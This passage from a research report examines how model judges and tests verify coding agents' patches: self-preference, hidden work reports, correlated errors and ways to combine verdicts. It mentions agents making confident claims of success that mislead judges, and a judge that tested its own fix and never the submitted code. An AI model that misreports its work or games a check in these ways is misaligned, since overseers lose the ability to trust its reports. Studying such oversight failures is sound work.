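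|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models (10 programs) | 7.55 | 8.22 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI's models (8 programs) | 6.94 | 7.94 | 1.00 |
| Google's models (10 programs) | 6.60 | 7.67 | 1.08 |

GPT-5 was more generous to all three companies' models, so Canedo concludes that it is lenient and that neither judge favours its own family. But the figures don't rule out favouritism. The difference is smallest in the first row, as it would be if Sonnet favoured Anthropic's code, although with so few programs and no significance test, this could easily be chance. Elsewhere, Canedo gives GPT-5's average leniency as 0.42 points, which is lower than every difference in the table.

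*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found mixed results in a larger set of runs by web agents. Three of 14 comparisons between judges and agents of the same family were nominally significant. A Claude judge accepted more of Claude's failed runs than of other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, and a Qwen judge accepted more of Qwen's successes, but a Llama judge accepted fewer of Llama's failures. Li considers these results compatible with a modest preference for the judge's own family or no preference.

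### Does a different model review better?

Even an unbiased judge is only useful if it can find the faults. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in Codex) as writer and reviewer on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and returned a final program. Each review was a single pass with no memory of earlier attempts, even when a model reviewed its own draft.

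| Writer | Draft alone | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| Codex | 71.6% correct | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Codex gained 15 correct programs when it reviewed its own drafts and 21 when Claude reviewed them, so most of the benefit didn't require a different model. Review by a different model wasn't enough to ensure improvement, since Codex broke four times as many of Claude's drafts as it fixed. Even the better pairing of the two models did slightly worse than Claude alone.

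These reviewers had to return a program, so they could damage correct work, which a judge that only gives a verdict can't do. The problems were also short and self-contained. Even with these limits, the experiment gives a team little reason to choose a weaker judge just because another company made it. A different model might still be valuable because it makes different mistakes, as the next section discusses.

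### Withholding the work report

A work report might mislead a judge, so many designs hide it. Li tested whether this matters, using patches that 21 agent configurations had written for 100 SWE-bench problems. The judges saw each patch in three versions:

- The patch alone.
- The patch with the agent's final message about it.
- The patch with the same agent's final message about a different problem.

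The judges always had the project's name and the bug report, but they couldn't run code. The hidden tests determined which patches had failed. The table shows what changed when the judge received the right message as well as the patch.

| Judge | Acceptance of failed patches | 95% interval | Acceptance of correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 | −0.5 points |
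| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 | −0.4 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 | −0.4 points |

Li had predicted that the reports would increase false acceptance. Two of the three estimates are decreases, and none differs detectably from zero. The intervals make an average increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. Messages about the wrong problem also made no detectable difference, so the reports, whether helpful or misleading, seem to have influenced the judges very little.

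The average may hide opposite effects for different agents. For Gemini, the effect ranged from −20 to +11 points between agents, but each agent had few patches and this analysis was exploratory. The experiment also covers only short closing messages beside a diff, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge reads a long log full of the builder's explanations or a conversation with a customer. Li notes that Advani's work on false success describes confident closing messages misleading judges.

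Hiding the report didn't make these judges reliable. In Li's main experiment, which used only patches, Gemini and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66% of the typical agent's failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. Some of these patches may have been correct. Another model, which could see the maintainers' own fix, disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted, so faulty tests leave most of the false acceptances unexplained.

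### The same judge, a newer agent

Teams often use one fixed judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on both versions. Li tested this condition on 35 public sets of SWE-bench patches, all produced by one simple agent program running different models.

GPT-6 Sol's false acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent, and the other two judges' rates varied even more. The judges were more likely to accept failed patches from stronger agents. On the same tasks, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent program, OpenHands, found the same pattern on the same 250 problems. Stronger agents' mistakes may look more plausible, but Li's data don't show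 whether that is the reason.

As a result, a judge can exaggerate an upgrade. One change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a higher-effort configuration lowered the success rate on the hidden tests by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed an improvement of 8.0 points, and GPT-6 Sol's showed 9.6. Across 20 version changes and three judges, the verdicts indicated a clear improvement in eight cases where the tests couldn't confirm one, and missed an improvement in three. In Li's simulations, a judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent disagreed with the tests at least as often, so these counts alone don't prove a bias towards newer versions, and the false acceptance rates are better evidence of one.

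A team might try to correct for the judge's errors by measuring them on the old version and applying this formula to both:

estimated success rate = (share of all patches accepted − false acceptance rate) / (share of correct patches accepted − false acceptance rate)

Suppose the old version solves 68% of tasks and the new one 70%. The judge accepts 90% of correct patches from either version, but 60% of the old version's wrong patches and 66% of the new version's. Its acceptance rate then rises from 80.4% to 82.8%, an apparent gain of 2.4 points when the true gain is 2. If the formula corrects both acceptance rates using the old version's error rates, the estimated solve rates are 68% and 76%, an apparent gain of 8 points. The correction divides by 0.3 (90% minus 60%), so it more than triples the effect of the change in false acceptance.

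The same thing happened with the real patches. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between versions were off by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting them with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Li recommends running real tests or having experts check the work on a random sample of tasks for both versions before a release.

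A judge's instructions can also make it measure something other than what the team intends. In tau-bench's retail tasks, the official scoring put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts as the judge put it 17.8 points ahead. GPT-6 Sol had the shop's policy, which prohibits writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. A company that cares about the rule would want these rejections, but one that cares only about the final state would choose the worse agent if it relied on this judge.

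### Test results and claims about test results

If a judge can't determine whether a patch works, the obvious remedy is to give it test results. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of evidence on 122 submissions by GPT-5.4, of which 90 were defective. One kind listed the changed code, the requirements and possible gaps, which nobody had verified by running anything. The other included the results of the official hidden tests.

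| Judge | Defective submissions rejected: unchecked notes → official results | Correct submissions rejected: unchecked notes → official results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

Five of the six judges improved on both measures, and two made no mistakes. But the same official tests determined which submissions counted as correct, so the judges had effectively received the answers. Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper limit for this reason. More surprisingly, some judges still got the answer wrong. In other parts of the study, small models sometimes wrote that the official tests had failed when their evidence showed that the tests had passed. When a test result settles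 the question, a program should therefore act on it directly.

A bare statement that tests passed is much less useful. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) contrasts Guo and colleagues' result with a study by Zhan and colleagues (2026), in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts. The two findings are compatible, because a judge can use official results to tell correct patches from defective ones when those results differ, but it learns nothing from a statement that would accompany both. Agents' own claims about tests are often uninformative for this reason, since most agents stop once their tests pass.

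Farrag's own experiment lies between these extremes. Six models judged 1,036 short programs, of which 424 were labelled "correct". In one condition, the models also saw the results of running the examples in the written requirement, including the returned and expected values. This lowered false rejection by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptance by 0.5. When Farrag removed programs that were labelled "correct" but turned out to have defects, the reduction in false rejection shrank to 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. A few examples from the requirement evidently help a judge much less than a good set of hidden tests.

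A judge may also use its tools badly. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, judge 300 of the programs with permission to run code. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 cases, and in 168 of them it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that. Those runs could show that the fix worked, but not that the submitted program was wrong. Instructions for a judge should require it to reproduce the alleged fault in the submitted program before testing a fix.

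Judges can also write new tests. Guo and colleagues had a model generate a test for each patch and kept the test only if it failed on the original code. Of the patches that failed their generated test, 82% were defective. Only 30% of the patches that passed were correct, about the same as the share among all submissions that changed any code, so a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was correct.

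### What to ask a judge for

Farrag mainly asked whether judges become too strict when they have to explain a rejection and propose a fix. Jin and Chen had earlier found that they do, and that this raised the false rejection rate by an average of 18.8 points. In Farrag's replication, the rate rose by 5.4 points, from 10.6% to 16.0%. Without the mislabelled programs, the increase was 2.2 points.

Farrag found 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels but failed on valid inputs. In one of the benchmarks, the published tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. Farrag also checked what the judges had written about 39 of the newly confirmed defects. In 29 cases, a judge that rejected the program had already named the problem.

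The explanations were also useful. When judges correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted defect, according to another model, and 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the task's tests. Farrag estimates that for every 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, asking for explanations and fixes would cause about two additional false rejections and yield about nine working fixes. The programs were short single functions, so the figures could be quite different for a large change to a real project. But an explanation that names a failing input gives a developer something to check, unlike a bare "reject".

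### What a judge loses without the report

There is reason to hide the work report from the judge even if it doesn't measurably bias the verdict. A developer can compare the report with a verdict reached without it, and agreement between them is stronger evidence than if the judge had read the builder's conclusions first. Li's results suggest that a short report does little harm to a judge that reads only diffs, but they don't show that every judge can resist persuasion.

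Hiding the report also makes omissions harder to catch, because they are hard to see in a diff. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, an agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject anything other than true or false in one search option. The agent's patch checked whether the value was in the list `(True, False)` and included a test. The check looks right, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1. Among 11 defective submissions in the set used to develop the method, GPT-4.1 caught only 27% from the patch alone, and the small Llama model accepted all nine that omitted something.

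The builder may know about such a gap and say so. In another part of the study, agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had planted. This depends on the agent's honesty, and an agent can't report a gap it doesn't know about, as in the Django case. But a judge who never sees the report misses these admissions. The full log isn't a good substitute for the report, because none of the six judges did best with the log, and one caught only 17% of the omissions that way.

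Withholding the report doesn't fully hide the builder's opinion either. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models as judges of code and found that misleading comments and changes to variable names could affect their verdicts. A comment such as "handles all invalid values" makes the same claim as a sentence in the report, and it reaches the judge with the diff. A developer could strip comments from the judge's copy, but they may also explain why the code is written as it is. (Removing the builder's reasoning from the input of a trained judge is a different measure, which a later section covers.)

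A reasonable compromise is to have the judge record a first verdict from the request, the code and its own checks before it sees the report. None of these studies tested this order, and a judge might defend its first verdict instead of reconsidering it. A second judge could avoid this by starting from the report, as long as it doesn't see the first judge's verdict.

Even a judge that inspects the evidence itself can be swayed by a hint. In one case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias, a judge had to decide whether an agent had reorganised a folder correctly. The judge looked at the files both with and without a biasing cue, and each time confirmed that the agent had moved all 21. With the cue, it still marked the requirement as unmet, on a reading it called "debatable", and gave the run 45%.

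## When do two checks count as independent evidence?

A passing test suite and a judge's approval are both reasons to trust a patch, but the approval adds less evidence if the two checks tend to miss the same faults.

In a hypothetical example, a builder agent writes 2,000 patches, half of them correct. The tests pass 95% of the correct patches and 40% of the wrong ones. A reviewer accepts 90% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones.

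The tests pass 950 right patches and 400 wrong ones, so a pass raises the chance that a patch is right from 50% to 70% (950 out of 1,350). If the reviewer then accepts the usual 90% of the right patches and 30% of the wrong ones, 855 right patches and 120 wrong ones pass both checks, and the chance rises to 88% (855 out of 975).

But all 300 wrong patches that the reviewer accepts might be among the 400 wrong ones that pass the tests. Then 855 right patches and 300 wrong ones would have both approvals, so a patch with both would have only a 74% chance of being right. Both checks are as accurate as before, but the reviewer's approval now adds about 4 percentage points instead of 17.

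The 88% figure assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among wrong patches, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing the other, and the same holds among right patches. Conditionally independent checks can still agree often, because good checks both accept most right patches. In the independent version of the example, the reviewer accepts 72% of the patches that pass the tests but only 60% of all patches. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't prove that two checks share mistakes.

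### Putting a number on a verdict

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours "right" over "wrong":

likelihood ratio = (share of right patches with this result) / (share of wrong patches with this result)

A test pass in the example has a ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and the reviewer's acceptance has a ratio of 0.90/0.30, or 3. A result with a ratio of 1 carries no information. A judge converts the chance that the patch is correct into odds (50% is 1 to 1) and multiplies the odds by the ratio. If the checks are conditionally independent, both ratios apply in full, and the odds become about 7.1 to 1, which is 88% again. If every wrong patch that the reviewer accepts also passes the tests, the reviewer accepts 75% of the wrong patches that pass, and the ratio for acceptance falls from 3 to 0.90/0.75, or 1.2.

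The same calculation can be reversed to estimate likelihood ratios from published results. In the multi-stage tasks of Wang and colleagues, 50.4% of all stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 52.7% of stages that ended on a passing self-test. The odds rose from 1.02 to 1.11, so a passing self-test had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, while a failing one had a ratio of about 0.8. Matching one test pass in the invented example would take about nine independent results as weak as that passing self-test, but repeated tests by the same agent are unlikely to be independent.

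### How checks come to share mistakes

Several kinds of dependence have already come up in earlier cases:

- The builder misreads the task and writes both the code and the tests accordingly, as in the shop discount that started at the wrong amount.
- The builder and the judge are models that learned the same misconception from overlapping training data.
- The judge reads the builder's account and adopts its assumptions, although Li found no detectable effect from short reports.
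- Everything runs in one environment, so a package that only the builder's machine has can hide a fault both from the tests and from a reviewer who tries the program there.

Checks can also miss the same faults without any such contact, because some faults are harder to find. Suppose that half of the wrong patches in the example have subtle faults and half have obvious ones. The tests pass 75% of the subtle group and 5% of the obvious group, while the reviewer accepts 60% and none. The tests still pass 40% of wrong patches overall, the reviewer still accepts 30%, and the checks are independent within each group. But 22.5% of all wrong patches now get both approvals instead of 12%, and the chance that a doubly approved patch is right falls from 88% to 79%.

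### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable through *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating an output as correct whenever both agreed, without working out the right answer.

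*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system without discussing it with each other. The program reads radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

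Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. From each program's failure rate, Knight and Leveson calculated how often at least two would fail on the same input if they failed independently. Their published statistic implies about 126 such inputs, but they found 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some inputs caused failures in programs from both of the two universities.

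One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused such faults, so a clearer task description might not have prevented them.

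About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everybody. Or compilers and testing may have removed the one-off slips and left the shared misconceptions. If that also happens with coding agents, the faults that survive the tests are the ones a second checker is most likely to miss.

The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that assuming independence overstates the reliability of N-version programming, but not that the technique was useless. Some supporters of the technique disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

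Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

| Results on one million inputs | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
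|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two would fail by chance | About 126 | About 115 |
| Inputs on which at least two did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

Programs written with different agent tools often failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 87 of the 158 pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

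Ron and colleagues list the shared specification, overlapping training data and related models as possible causes, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. They also found that a majority vote among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so even versions that share faults can be worth combining.

The pattern also appears outside missile geometry. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 contest-style problems in five languages. A majority vote among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

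All three experiments compare programs, but checking a program often involves similar work to writing one. Anyone who writes the expected answer for a test, or decides by reading whether code is right, solves part of the task again and can repeat the builder's mistake.

### Safety arguments with two legs

Safety engineers face the same question when they combine different kinds of evidence. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used an argument with two "legs", each meant to support the claim separately. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence a second leg can add.

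One leg might be testing. If the software handles 4,603 demands without a failure, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real use. The other might be a mathematical proof that the program meets its formal specification, though the proof is worth little if the specification is wrong.

In one of their numerical examples, each leg gives 90% confidence if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat a leg with false assumptions as worthless, so one leg alone gives 81%. What a second leg adds depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false together:

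| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 1%, as with independent assumptions | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10%, so they are always false together | 81% |

They also assume that two sound legs are no better than one, so the result can't exceed 90%. They doubt that the legs' assumptions would be independent in practice. An engineer who finds that the tests didn't resemble real use has reason to suspect that the specification is wrong too, because both mistakes suggest a poor understanding of the system.

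*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a more detailed model of testing combined with proof. Testing needs an *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether each output is right. In one example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and both the tests and the proof succeed. If the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the safety claim is 0.02%. If the oracle is wrong in all those cases, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high.

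With a coding agent, the expected answers in the tests are the oracle, and the builder's reading of the request is the specification. A builder that writes its own tests is close to the 9.8% case, because the expected answers come from that same reading of the request. In a less extreme example, each line of evidence alone leaves a 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%.

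Good results can lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence in the software from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a perfect record makes it more likely that the oracle is missing failures. They found this case by searching possible starting beliefs, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. But it would have been right to suspect the oracle for the benchmark in Farrag's study whose tests never ran their checks.

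### Correlated errors between language models

If two models make unrelated mistakes, one can catch many of the other's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the wrong answers. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

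Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models can be expected to agree on them more often than if they chose at random. An error in the answer key would also make good models seem to share a mistake. Still, a judge that makes the same mistake as the builder will mark the wrong answer as right, whatever the reason they share it. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves.

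*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. The researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy, so the bias extends beyond a model's preference for its own work. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

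A panel of judges has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

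Here k is the number of judges, and the correlation is between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. The panel was therefore right 90.9% of the time when it agreed, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli also checked whether the panel did badly only because some items were hard for every judge. Grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them explained 7% to 14% of the shortfall. These were ambiguous language questions, so a panel that judges patches might be worth more or less than two votes.

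### Does a different family of model help?

Many teams choose a judge from a different company to avoid shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break down the rate at which two checks accept the same false claim:

joint false acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two false acceptance rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors. The first term is what the joint false acceptance rate would be if the checks were independent, and the second is what shared mistakes add. With error rates of 10% and 5%, joint false acceptance is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if they overlap completely.

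Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to classify the claims from each model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, errors had a correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the rate at which both probes in a pair accepted a false claim was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, that rate was slightly higher across families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models shared a family was a poor guide to how a particular pair would perform.

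In the invented example, the tests accept 40% of wrong patches and the reviewer accepts 30%. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the chance that a patch approved by both is right from 81% to 83%. Halving the reviewer's false acceptance rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, raises it to 87%. A team that replaces an accurate reviewer with a weaker one from another company could easily make its approvals less reliable.

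### How to measure the dependence

Agreement alone doesn't show how many mistakes two judges share. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial test that works without knowing the right answers. They showed both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, so someone has to establish which claim is true to detect the error.

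The direct method is to collect a sample of wrong patches and count how many pass both checks. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong patches, the tests pass 40 and the reviewer accepts 30. If the checks were independent, about 12 patches would pass both (40 × 30 / 100). Nogueira and colleagues compare programs' failures in the same way and also calculate how far the count is likely to vary by chance. By their formula, the count here would usually fall between 7 and 17, so 20 patches passing both would be clear evidence of shared mistakes. With only 20 wrong patches and the same proportions, 4 passing both instead of the expected 2.4 would be weak evidence, because chance would produce at least 4 about one time in seven.

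The sample has to include patches that both checks accepted, because a team that re-examines only rejected or disputed patches will never find the mistakes the checks share. Whoever labels the patches also needs evidence from outside both checks. If the hidden tests decide which patches are wrong, every patch that passes them is labeled correct, and the count of shared mistakes will be zero by definition. The patches should also come from the current builder, since Li found that judges' false acceptance rates varied widely between agents.

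A team that also labels some correct patches can calculate a likelihood ratio for the two approvals together without assuming independence. If 85.5% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones pass both checks, the ratio is 4.3, compared with 7.1 if the checks were independent. Starting from even odds, a patch with both approvals then has an 81% chance of being correct.

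## How are the verdicts combined, and what is gained?

A team with two verdicts on the same patch needs a rule for combining them into one decision. It can require both checks to pass, accept the patch if either passes, or send disagreements to a person. With several patches for one task, it can also use one check to rank them and another to break ties.

The table applies the first three rules to the earlier example, in which tests and a reviewer check 2,000 patches, half of them correct. The figures assume that the checks' errors are independent and that the person is always right.

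| Rule | Right patches accepted (of 1,000) | Wrong patches accepted (of 1,000) | Patches a person has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 950 | 400 | 0 |
| Reviewer alone | 900 | 300 | 0 |
| Both must accept | 855 | 120 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 995 | 580 | 0 |
| A person settles disagreements | 995 | 120 | 600 |

Requiring both approvals keeps out most of the wrong patches but also rejects 145 correct ones. Independence hardly affects this number, because the share of correct patches with both approvals is always between 85% and 90%. The number of checks matters more, since five independent checks that each pass 95% of correct work pass only 77% of it together, and ten pass 60%. Adding a check that rarely finds a fault can therefore do more harm than good.

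Sending disagreements to a person recovers 140 of those 145 correct patches but requires 600 reviews. It doesn't stop any more wrong patches than requiring both approvals does, because the person never sees the 120 wrong patches that both checks approve.

### Vetoes and majority votes

A team with a larger panel can choose how many objections it takes to reject something. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled part of this feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

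A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because more than half of the judges had to object to the same item. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that majority votes among models add little, since the models' errors aren't independent.

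Even the better rule made many mistakes. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so out of 1,000 items the panel would correctly reject about 23 and wrongly reject about 42. The best number of objections to require also had to be chosen using the labelled data, and another task might need a different number. The judges were older models, none newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### One check ranks and another breaks ties

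*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest controlled comparison of combined and separate checks. The researchers had their coding model attempt each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified 26 times, then compared ways of choosing one patch per problem.

One way to choose among the patches was to run tests. A second model, trained to write tests, explored the project and wrote new ones for the bug. Among the patches that did best on the project's existing tests, the one that passed the most new tests was chosen. The other way was to use a trained judge, which read the task, the action log and the patch but couldn't run anything. It answered "yes" or "no", and the patch's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

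| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| By generated tests | 43.7% |
| By the judge | 42.8% |
| By both | 51.0% |
| By a perfect chooser | 64.4% |

All three methods chose from the same attempts, so their scores differ only because of which attempts they chose. Using the tests to choose raised the score by 9.3 points over a single attempt, using the judge raised it by 8.4, and combining the two raised it by 16.6. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that each check mostly corrected choices the other would have got wrong.

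The tests' main weakness was that they often gave right and wrong patches the same result. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished between the top-ranked right and wrong patches. Many didn't reproduce the bug, so they passed even without a fix, and others failed even on the correct solution. On a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning that they passed wrong patches and failed right ones.

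The judge rarely produces ties, because its score can take any value between 0 and 1. But Jain, Singh and colleagues argue that it leans on the agent's stated reasoning. They trained judges on different inputs and measured how many problems each solved:

- 42.8% with the patch and the log.
- 37.6% with the patch alone.
- 41.4% in a condition that tested the role of the agent's written thoughts.

In one case where the judge accepted a wrong patch, the two passages that received the most attention were the agent's own statements that it had reproduced the bug and that the fix worked. Attention measures how heavily a model weights each part of its input.

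This is suggestive but not conclusive, because it is a single case and attention is a rough guide to what decides a model's answer. The drop from 42.8% to 37.6% shows that the log is useful, but the log also contains commands and their output, so the drop doesn't show that the judge relies on the agent's opinion. Li found no detectable effect from short reports, but those judges hadn't been trained on agents' logs, where confident statements may well correlate with success.

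### The formula, with four patches

The combined score is simple:

combined score = number of new tests passed + judge's score

Only the patches with the judge's *n* highest scores make the shortlist. A shortlisted patch that does worse than another on the existing tests gets zero for the new ones. The test score is a whole number and the judge's score is at most 1, so the judge's score can only break ties within the shortlist.

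In this invented example, the shortlist has three places, there are ten new tests, and all four patches pass the existing tests.

| Patch | Judge's score | New tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 6 | 6.92 |
| B | 0.71 | 8 | 8.71 |
| C | 0.64 | 8 | 8.64 |
| D | 0.15 | 9 | Not on the shortlist |

A would win on the judge's score alone, and D would win on the tests alone. The combined rule drops D, whose extra pass might come from a toxic test, and prefers B to C on the judge's score. If B had broken an existing test, its score would be 0.71 and C would win.

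Jain, Singh and colleagues also measured what each part contributes. The full rule solved 51.0% of the problems. Using only the judge and the existing tests solved 47.4%, so the new tests added 3.6 points. Dropping the shortlist gave 49.8%, a difference of only six problems out of 500. Adding tests helped more than adding attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the rule solved 47.6%. Five more attempts raised this to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test-writing raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

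### Do the gains hold up with other models?

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied the same rule to a stronger coding model. The model solved 42.2% of the same benchmark with a single attempt and 59.0% when the combined rule chose among 16 attempts. A perfect chooser would have reached 71.0%. Tests alone or a judge alone again did worse than the combination.

In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) reran both systems with new attempts. They got 59.3% for DeepSWE, almost the published figure. For R2E-Gym's model they got 46.6% from 16 attempts, compared with 49.4% in the original study. They generated only one set of tests per problem, which may explain part of the difference.

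In this workflow, the judge first scores all 16 attempts and discards half. The existing tests and then the new tests narrow down the rest, and the workflow uses the judge's scores to choose among those left. For DeepSWE, these checks used about 1,050,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem, more than the 850,000 it took to write all 16 patches. The judge used most of those tokens to read long logs.

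Han and colleagues replaced the judge's first reading with a comparison between the coding model's internal states and those from earlier successes and failures. This solved 60.1% of tasks and cut the cost of checking by 62%, but it only works for models whose internal states are accessible. A much simpler filter, which keeps the eight attempts with the fewest steps, did nearly as well. It led to 58.4% for DeepSWE and 47.6% for R2E-Gym's model, and the second figure is a point higher than with the judge as the filter. The first filter evidently doesn't need much judgement, at least when it keeps half of the attempts.

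A better judge can also make the tests look less necessary. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that could read much longer logs and had it choose from 32 attempts by two versions of Qwen3-Coder.

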